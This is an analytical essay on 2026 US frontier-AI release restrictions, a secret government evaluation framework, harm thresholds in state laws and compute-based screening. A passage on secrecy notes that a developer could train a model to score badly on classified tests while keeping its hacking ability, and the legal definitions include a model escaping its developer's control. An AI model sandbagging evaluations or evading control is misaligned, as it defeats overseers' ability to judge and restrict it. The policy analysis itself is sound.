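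Lutnick had reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the ban had also cut off cyber defenders working for America's international partners, who were among those the restricted releases were supposed to help.

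### GPT-5.6, 25 June to 9 July

While Fable 5 was off the market, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that this now happened with "models of that caliber".

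That phrase is probably the closest thing to a capability criterion that anyone made public that summer. Like "more powerful than GPT-4" in the 2023 pause letter, it compares a new model with a familiar one, and it has the same weakness. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test called ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" cyber level in its own safety framework. Whether the model was "Mythos-like" depends on which of these results is used.

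OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved each company, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. OpenAI complied but argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and everyone else.

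CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). OpenAI said the government had given it a green light, and it released the model to the public on 9 July. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. It is not public what the extra tests had to show before everyone was satisfied.

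### The framework that stayed secret

The 60 days ran out at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went over the finished version with invited companies and planned no public release. The order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, and it did not require anyone to publish the framework, so keeping it private was a separate decision.

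Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources familiar with the White House meetings. They told Axios that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log who used them, and officials from several agencies would take part. The government encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they meant to release. In September, a source summarized the definition more bluntly, telling Axios that the government was saying "you know what I mean" to industry (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

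The big developers probably know which models would be restricted. An informal understanding can work for a while when only a few companies have ever built a model of this kind, and it avoids a fixed number that would quickly become outdated. It works much less well for a company approaching the frontier for the first time, which may not have taken part in the discussions.

If the reported wording is right, it also leaves out every open-weight model, however capable. There are practical reasons for this, since nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published, and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over foreign laboratories. One lobbyist told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. But two models with identical hacking ability could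 be treated differently because one developer published the weights, even though users can remove the published model's safeguards. A developer that found the review burdensome would also have a small incentive to publish its weights.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, has since sued federal agencies for information about the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November the government declined to produce key documents despite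 an agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### Reasons for secrecy and reasons against it

Officials have said little in public about why the framework is secret, but there is a reasonable case for keeping at least part of it secret. A developer that knows the test questions can deliberately train its model to do well or badly on them, and the questions can also end up in the training data by accident. A developer hoping to avoid designation could lower its model's score by suppressing only the skills on the test, leaving the rest of the model's hacking ability intact. Cyber tests can also contain real, unpatched vulnerabilities. A list of the tasks that most worry the NSA would show foreign intelligence services where it thinks American systems are weak.

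These are good reasons for hiding the test questions, but much weaker ones for hiding which kinds of model are covered, who decides, how long the decision takes and how a developer can challenge it. The government could publish a description of the level of ability that matters, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and still classify the networks it uses for the test. A determined developer might learn something from that description, but the companies with the strongest models have already read the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" in Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

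A secret standard gives developers no notice. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government for weeks but learned only three days after launch that the model was unacceptable. Developers also have no obvious way to appeal. Kessler confirmed that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that ordinary licence decisions require, and no interagency review took place in this case. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

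Secrecy also leaves room for favouritism, and Anthropic's history with the administration strengthens that concern. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI faced restrictions too, which counts against the idea that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after launch, but that may be because OpenAI agreed to wait and Anthropic, according to Sacks, did not. Without a published standard, outsiders can't easily check whether the government treated the two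 companies equally.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported fears among small and open-source laboratories that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that only the big companies have read the rules. This advantage is real but limited, because the big companies are also the ones whose launches the government may delay.

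The legal authority for the June letter was also doubtful. American export law covers handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which it treats as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users send questions over the internet and get answers back, without receiving the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the law is a poor fit for this kind of use. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from specific countries, but his letter covered nearly all foreigners.

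Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on a large number of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation, so access eventually gives away the technology. The essay answers that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary compiled software, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude that software. Rozenshtein, by contrast, thought it at least plausible that Commerce had the authority, because answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. He still called the letter "standardless", and noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law reached that far. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

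### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives the fullest argument that the government's restrictions amount to licensing. No single step does, he argues, but together they do. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and any company considering refusal has seen what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but he objects to a president doing it alone and in secret. Under the present arrangement, he points out, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National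 Committee, and the public might never find out.

Some critics think the government shouldn't vet models. One quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the June order a mistake that set up the machinery for licensing, and called the classification of its details "egregious". Such critics can point out that every week of review keeps a useful tool from defenders while Chinese laboratories keep publishing strong models, and that officials rarely give up a power once they have it. The argument is quite convincing when other models can already do the same thing, as Anthropic claimed of the Amazon findings. It is less convincing when a model is the first to reach a new level of hacking ability, because hospitals and water companies would suffer much of the harm from a bad release and have no say in the developer's decision.

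Others criticise the order for doing too little. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) considers its structure sound but thinks the order should have been mandatory. Anthropic takes a similar position, although it suffered most. In its statement on 12 June, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress have since introduced bills to replace the current arrangement, and in September the president issued a separate order on "super intelligence".

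The administration says that companies take part voluntarily and that no one needs permission. This accurately describes the June order, but it leaves out that month's letter to Anthropic, which imposed a licence requirement under a different law. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI acted voluntarily with GPT-5.6. No legal order forced it to wait, but it was deciding whether to accept a government request while its main rival's best models were off the market. Kessler later made the connection explicit when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway.

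"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of June and July 2026. It is harder to say whether the term still fits, because outsiders can't easily tell whether companies volunteer because they find the testing useful or because they fear another letter. That would become clear if a developer declined the review and released its model anyway.

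## Deciding how much harm is too much

The US government could have avoided some of the arguments of June 2026 by publishing a threshold. But officials would first have had to decide how much harm the threshold was meant to prevent, and what probability of that harm they would accept.

### From a limit on harm to a limit on capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how to derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. A company or regulator first states how much risk it will accept. It might, for instance, limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack costing a given sum. Experts then model the paths to that harm and estimate how much a more capable model would help at each step. They use these estimates to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the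 capability threshold, which developers can test for.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government decides no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over a thousand people. Analysts estimate that 100 people a year seriously attempt such an attack, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The yearly chance is then already about 1 in 10,000, and a model that doubled every attacker's odds would add about another 1 in 10,000, which is the limit. The capability threshold is therefore a doubling of attackers' odds, and a developer can look for it by comparing how well novices do at the relevant tasks with and without the model.

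If 1,000 people try each year instead of 100, doubling each attacker's odds would add ten times the permitted risk, so a model could improve those odds by only a tenth. The government still accepts the same amount of harm, but the limit on capability is ten times stricter. That limit therefore depends on the number of attackers, which nobody knows well.

Koessler and her co-authors favour risk thresholds mainly because they are more principled. A company that sets only a capability threshold cannot explain why it drew the line there. If it also states how much risk it accepts, outsiders can check whether its limits on biology and hacking are equally strict, and the company will find it harder to move the line once a profitable model is ready for sale. A developer can also meet a risk threshold by adding safeguards that make a model harder to misuse, not only by making the model less capable.

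The main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable and easy to manipulate, since a company can get the answer it wants by adjusting a few uncertain inputs. Participants in the 2024 expert survey by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Another objection is that a risk threshold forces people to say openly how many deaths they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this decision implicitly whenever they release a model.

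"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" concludes that companies should define risk thresholds now and use them to help set capability thresholds, but should rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds could be used more directly in these decisions. The paper also recommends that regulators work on risk thresholds, because a government has more right than a company to decide what risks the public must bear.

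*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says companies have mostly skipped the first part of this advice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right worry but are too imprecise to enforce consistently. OpenAI's safety framework describes severe harm as death or injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still scored the framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because it gives no probability for that harm.

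### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American legislators have also set a threshold for severity but not for probability. Most now use a definition of "catastrophic risk" from *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier models. The definition covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

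The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. An attack on a hospital network by a criminal who closely directs the model may therefore fall outside the definition, even though fear of human attackers was the main reason for the restricted releases of 2026.

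The casualty threshold changed several times. California's vetoed SB 1047 set it at $500 million in damage or "mass casualties", without saying how many. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators later halved that number, which widened the definition, while weakening much of the rest of the bill. For example, they dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

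The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*. In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a final version that aligned key definitions with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The final text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses "more than fifty people" and the same three routes to harm.

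Two bills in the Illinois General Assembly also used 100, but the one that became law in July 2026 has a definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan used much the same definition in their draft Great American AI Act, released soon after the president's June order. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that they left out the words "single incident". Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, also uses the definition.

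Legislators seem to have settled on 50 by bargaining and copying one another, since the figure moved between 50 and 100 while the $1 billion stayed the same. This is not necessarily a bad method, because any cut-off has to be set by choice, as an age limit of eighteen is, and a developer that sells its model in all three states benefits from a single definition.

The state laws require the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about it, but they don't ban models that pose such a risk either. Developers choose their own capability thresholds, and California can fine a company for breaking its own framework but not for setting a lenient threshold. Legislators have therefore defined how bad an incident must be but let companies decide how likely it may become before they act.

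### What a severity figure leaves open

Two hypothetical models show what the formula counts, though nobody could know their risks so exactly. Model A is certain to cause one accident every year that kills 40 people and injures nobody else. Model B has a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 10,000.

Model A's yearly accident falls below the threshold of 50, so it is not a catastrophic risk under the state laws, even though it is foreseeable. Model B's attack would far exceed the threshold. It won't happen in most years, but the average over many years, which statisticians call the expected toll, is 10,000 divided by 200, or 50 deaths a year. By that measure, Model B is somewhat worse than Model A. Over ten years, Model A would certainly kill 400 people, while Model B would have about a 5% chance of killing at least 10,000 and would otherwise kill nobody.

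Whether Model B legally poses a catastrophic risk depends on whether a 1 in 200 chance is "foreseeable and material". It probably is, given the number of lives at stake, but a court could not determine that from the statute alone. The severity half of the definition is a rule, like a speed limit, while the probability half is a standard, like a law against careless driving. A developer that thought the true chance was 1 in 20,000 might reasonably leave the attack out of its plans, but one that thought it was 1 in 20 plainly could not.

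The result would differ again if the law let officials stop a model only when the danger was *imminent*. Model B will most likely do no harm this year or next, so a judge might not call the attack imminent. Model A's accident is imminent but too small. Both models could then stay on sale, although together their expected toll is 90 deaths a year.

The words "single incident" matter just as much. A model that helped criminals steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 households would cause $2 billion of damage, but in 200,000 separate incidents. That would not count under the state laws but might under the federal draft. There is a case for the narrower definition, because fraud and product safety laws already deal with frequent small harms, and such harms give people time to notice and respond, which one enormous attack does not. But a government that adopts it should not describe everything below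 the figure as safe.

### Counting only the harm a model adds

So far the example has included all the harm in which a model plays a part, but some of that harm might have happened anyway. If other tools already give attackers a 1-in-250 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, and Model B raises this to 1 in 200, then withdrawing Model B would save an average of 10 lives a year, not 50. This difference is called marginal risk, and many developers of open-weight models want regulators to look at it. Koessler and colleagues discuss how hard it is to choose a baseline for it.

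The table assumes that the yearly chance of the attack would be 1 in 2,000 without any AI models, and that Model A's accidents would not happen without it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the incident happens | 40 | 10,000 |
| Chance each year | Certain | 1 in 200 |
| Expected deaths a year, in total | 40 | 50 |
| Expected deaths added, compared with a world without AI models | 40 | 45 |
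| Expected deaths added, compared with the models already available | 40 | 10 |
| More than 50 people in one incident? | No | Yes |

Model B is the more dangerous of the two in absolute terms and when compared with a world without AI, but it is by far the less dangerous when both are compared with existing models. A company deciding whether to release Model B can affect only the last 10 deaths, so it has some reason to focus on those. A government deciding how to treat the whole industry can affect 45 of the deaths, so it has more reason to measure from a fixed starting point.

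Added risk is also harder to measure, because it requires two uncertain estimates instead of one. If analysts put the chance of an attack between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 both with and without the new model, the added risk could be anywhere from zero to almost 1 in 100.

The state laws use a version of this idea for information. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists an exclusion for risks from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer can therefore cite a recipe in a public library, but cannot excuse its own model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same recipe. But the exclusion covers only information, and much of experts' concern about newer models is about their ability to adapt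 instructions, correct a novice's mistakes or do the work themselves.

### An attempt with real figures

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to calculate how much harm AI adds through cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a successful attack does. They then subtracted the result of the same calculation without AI. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

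They calculated that a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of damage a year if anyone could use it. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. Even ordinary public access with strong safeguards exceeded the limit. Taken literally, this limit would have kept models like Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 off general sale.

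Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative, so the $68 billion total shouldn't be taken literally. About 73% of it comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. Defenders also have good AI tools against these attacks, but the calculation leaves out any help AI gives them. If defenders cancelled out three-quarters of that part, the total would fall to about $31 billion. If they cancelled out all of it, about $18 billion would remain, which still supports the conclusion that unrestricted access adds more than $1 billion a year. However, that conclusion also depends on guesses about how much AI helps the more skilled attackers.

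The comparison with $1 billion is also imprecise, because the state laws' figure applies to one incident, while the $68 billion is a year's total of mostly small crimes, few of which would come anywhere near $1 billion. A model could therefore add all $68 billion without posing a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures aren't directly comparable and use the legal one only as a rough reference point.

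An extra $68 billion would raise losses of $500 billion by about 14%. The range for existing losses is so wide that such a rise could easily go unnoticed, although in principle victims' losses should eventually show whether the estimate is right.

For biological weapons, the researchers found too little evidence to calculate a limit. They divided an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a model raised the chance of getting through the planning stage from 20% to 80%, it would quadruple the chance of the whole attack, provided the other stages stayed the same. But existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning. No agreed tests measure how much AI helps with turning an agent into a usable weapon or spreading it, so the chance of the whole attack can't be calculated.

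### What aviation and nuclear regulators can count

Regulators of older technologies do set limits of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing have at most a one in a billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Model B's 1 in 200 chance of 10,000 deaths is fifty times the level above which British regulators treat a risk of death as unacceptable.

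Some regulators are stricter still about large accidents. Koessler and her co-authors cite a Dutch rule under which an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times less likely. One accident with 1,000 deaths adds as much to the expected toll as 1,000 accidents with one death each. The Dutch rule treats the single large accident as much worse, perhaps because it can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community. Anyone who shares that view would worry about Model B far more than its expected toll suggests.

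Engineers estimate aircraft failure rates as low as one in a billion flight hours by analyzing the aircraft's parts separately, since observing a single aircraft for that long would take about 114,000 years of continuous flight. If a crash requires three independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in a thousand hours, the chance of all three failing in a given hour is one in a billion. Manufacturers can measure the failure rate of each part, and millions of flights a year show whether the overall estimate is roughly right. The calculation still depends on the assumption that the failures are independent.

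AI developers can copy the arithmetic, but they lack the measurements it requires. No one has a reliable count of how many people would try to build a biological weapon, and those people, unlike worn machine parts, will change their methods when a safeguard stops them. A developer may replace a model within months, so a good safety record for one version is weak evidence about the next. Several safeguards may also fail together if the same trick gets past all of them. A general-purpose model can contribute to harm in so many ways that analysts may leave out the most important one, a difficulty that *Dark Speculation* (2025) also emphasises.

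At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, experts from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and officials to discuss how AI compares with their industries. The OECD's summary of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, includes the heading "Beware the analogy". Some participants pointed out that frontier systems are new, constantly changing and general-purpose, and that there is little data on past incidents. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

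Both sides can find support in the history of nuclear power. In 1975 a large study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of a serious reactor accident by multiplying the probabilities of failures in a chain, with few real accidents to check the result against. Critics attacked its treatment of uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. But regulators kept the method and improved it, because the study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator errors, both of which played a part in that accident. AI analysts could also learn from early estimates, though they have less to work with because AI systems change faster than reactors, whose designs stay much the same for decades.

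Participants in Paris also warned that precise numbers can hide value judgements. "One in a million" sounds like a measurement, but somebody chose it, and someone living beside the plant might have chosen differently. This is a good reason to say who chose a number and why, but a weaker reason to have no number. A company that releases a model without estimating the risk still accepts some chance of disaster on other people's behalf. If it publishes a rough estimate, critics can at least argue that it undercounted attackers or overrated its safeguards.

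The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* made a related argument before the summit, noting that experts in radiology and food safety set interim limits by consensus when data are scarce. It recommended starting with descriptions of dangerous capabilities and a ceiling on training compute, and turning these into numbers later where possible. Koessler and her co-authors reached a similar conclusion, and it is probably right for now. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is still useful for deciding whether biology deserves stricter limits than email fraud. But if the same estimate automatically determined whether a model was banned, it could keep a fairly harmless model off the market or let a very dangerous one through.

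## Deciding which models to examine

Even a rough estimate of one model's risk can take experts months, and developers publish far more models than anyone could study this closely. The website Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million, most of them small models or minor variations of others. Regulators therefore need a quick way to find the few that warrant close study.

Deciding which models to examine is called screening. An airport metal detector beeps at belt buckles as well as knives, so a beep only leads a guard to take a closer look. Similarly, an AI model above a screening threshold may be harmless, and crossing the threshold only means that somebody should examine the model or that its developer has to do some extra work.

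How sensitive the screen should be depends on what a developer has to do when its model is flagged. Lawmakers can tolerate many false alarms if the developer only has to fill in a form, but fewer if it has to hire auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that people also disagree about which mistake is worse, burdening a harmless company or overlooking a dangerous one. The second mistake is harder to correct, because a model that passes the screen may never be checked again.

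Most of the laws select models for examination by how much computation was used to train them. Some also consider the company's size, and several definitions from industry and researchers compare a model with the best ones available.

### Counting the computation

For a typical language model, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

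The parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. To process one token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so engineers count only those "active" ones.

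Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but 4% below the 10²⁶ threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. European officials would presume that the model needs special precautions, while California law would not classify it as a frontier model.

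Now suppose the developer spends another 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and software adjusts it to favour the approaches that worked. The total rises to 1.06 × 10²⁶, above the American threshold. The reinforcement learning counts because California's definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording.

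The developer can look up its own total, but outsiders often can't. If a company publishes the number of parameters and tokens, anybody can do the calculation above. If it publishes neither, an inspector could work from the hardware instead, but would need access to the data centre's records. For example, 50,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 56 days to train the model in the example. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, notes that the Chinese company Alibaba did not disclose the training compute of Qwen, its widely used family of open-weight models. Neither the businesses that build on Qwen nor the officials enforcing the law may therefore know whether it is over the threshold.

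### What counts as training

Somebody has to decide which computation to include in the formula, so it is less precise than it looks. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several hard cases, and a model at 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is so close to the American threshold that almost any of them could affect whether it crosses it.

Training runs often fail partway, and engineers restart them from an earlier saved copy. If the developer had to repeat 5% of the run and the repeated work counted, the model would cross 10²⁶ FLOP without having learned anything extra. Developers also use existing models to write training material, known as synthetic data. If that took another 10²⁵ FLOP and counted, the model would also cross the threshold. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, but the American state laws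 don't mention it.

Other cases may come up soon. A model that keeps learning while customers use it has no obvious end to its training. And if a developer uses a covered model to invent a much more efficient design, someone has to decide whether any of the first model's training compute counts toward the new model's total.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that officials can answer these questions, but worry that officials in different states will answer them differently, so a model might count as a frontier model in one state but not in another with a similar law. They also expect some developers to arrange their accounts to stay just below the threshold, which would push regulators into auditing training records without making anyone safer.

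Open-weight models raise a further problem. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively. If Airbnb fine-tunes a model whose original training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it might technically become a frontier developer, even if it only wants to improve its customer service. But if only the computation used for fine-tuning counts, a company could adapt another developer's near-frontier model and sell it with little oversight. Curl suggests counting the original training and the fine-tuning together, but regulating only companies with a substantial AI development business.

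California's law applies only if the developer "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Airbnb could reasonably argue that Alibaba used most of it. But the total includes the original training run as well as later changes to an existing model, so a court could rule either way.

### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Among models built at the same time with similar methods, those trained with more compute are still generally more capable, but three developments have weakened the link.

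The most important reason a compute threshold can miss capable models is that training methods improve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was much better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. R1 was built on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that model, about a sixth of GPT-4's total, and the reinforcement learning that followed added relatively little. R1 was one of the best models in the world at reasoning, yet its training compute was only about a third of the EU's threshold.

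Distillation also weakens the link between training computation and capability. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller "student" models, and one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. Training the student takes little computation because the developer of the larger "teacher" has already done most of the discovery. Curl thinks officials may have to add the teacher's computation to the student's, although tracing it would be difficult.

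The gap is smaller when one company trains both models. A teacher above 10²⁶ FLOP makes its developer a frontier developer under the state laws, so the company escapes only the duties that apply model by model, such as publishing a report when it releases the student. The gap is larger when a company trains a student on the answers of a rival's model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered some of these student models, as long as the distillation used more than $5 million of computation. New York dropped that clause when it adopted California's definitions.

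The third development is that models can use more computation when answering. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it has longer to work. The model in the worked example needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. Giving it 100,000 tokens of working instead of 1,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and may produce a much better answer, but adds nothing to its training total. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

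Even the leading companies do not always use more compute to train each new flagship model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were using the original training run as their example of how a proxy can go wrong. They thought that this run still mattered but that reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use had become relatively more important.

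Compute still matters, because a company with ten times the chips can use the same clever methods and will usually end up with a better model. But as methods improve, models below a fixed compute threshold can become more capable. Suppose a dangerous skill takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today and better methods cut that by two-thirds every year. After two years it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A government that wants to regulate every model with that skill would have to keep lowering its threshold, while one that wants to regulate only the leading models would have to keep raising it, because those models use more compute over time. Many arguments about whether the threshold is too high or too low are disagreements about which goal the government is pursuing.

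### The case against compute and the case for it

The best-known criticism of these thresholds is the computer scientist Sara Hooker's July 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that researchers can't reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models often outperform older ones many times their size. Hooker concluded that the thresholds governments had written would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments used thresholds anyway, she wanted them to be adjusted as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

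R1 and the small reasoning models, which appeared after she wrote, fit her argument well. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that no finding in the technical literature identifies 10²⁶ FLOP as the point where catastrophe becomes likely. Supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, mostly defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

The main argument for screening models by compute is that a developer plans its computing budget before training starts, but often learns what a model can do only after training, or even after release. By then, somebody may have stolen the weights or found a harmful use for them. Belfield accepts that measuring capability would be more direct, but prefers to screen by compute because a government can then ask for a risk assessment before training begins. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need scarce chips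 and very large data centres, and a company that can afford one can also cover the cost of some paperwork.

Belfield says his case depends on progress still coming mainly from more computation. He would find the approach much less attractive if better algorithms made a big difference or if developers could spread training across many sites. He also expected only a few companies to be able to do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a handful in 2026 to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

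Hooker's criticism is a strong objection to using compute to measure danger, but a weaker one to using it only to decide who has to run some tests. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who dislike the threshold, concede that nobody has found a property of models that works better as a trigger. They argue that screening directly for dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for them, because finding one would subject the developer to regulation.

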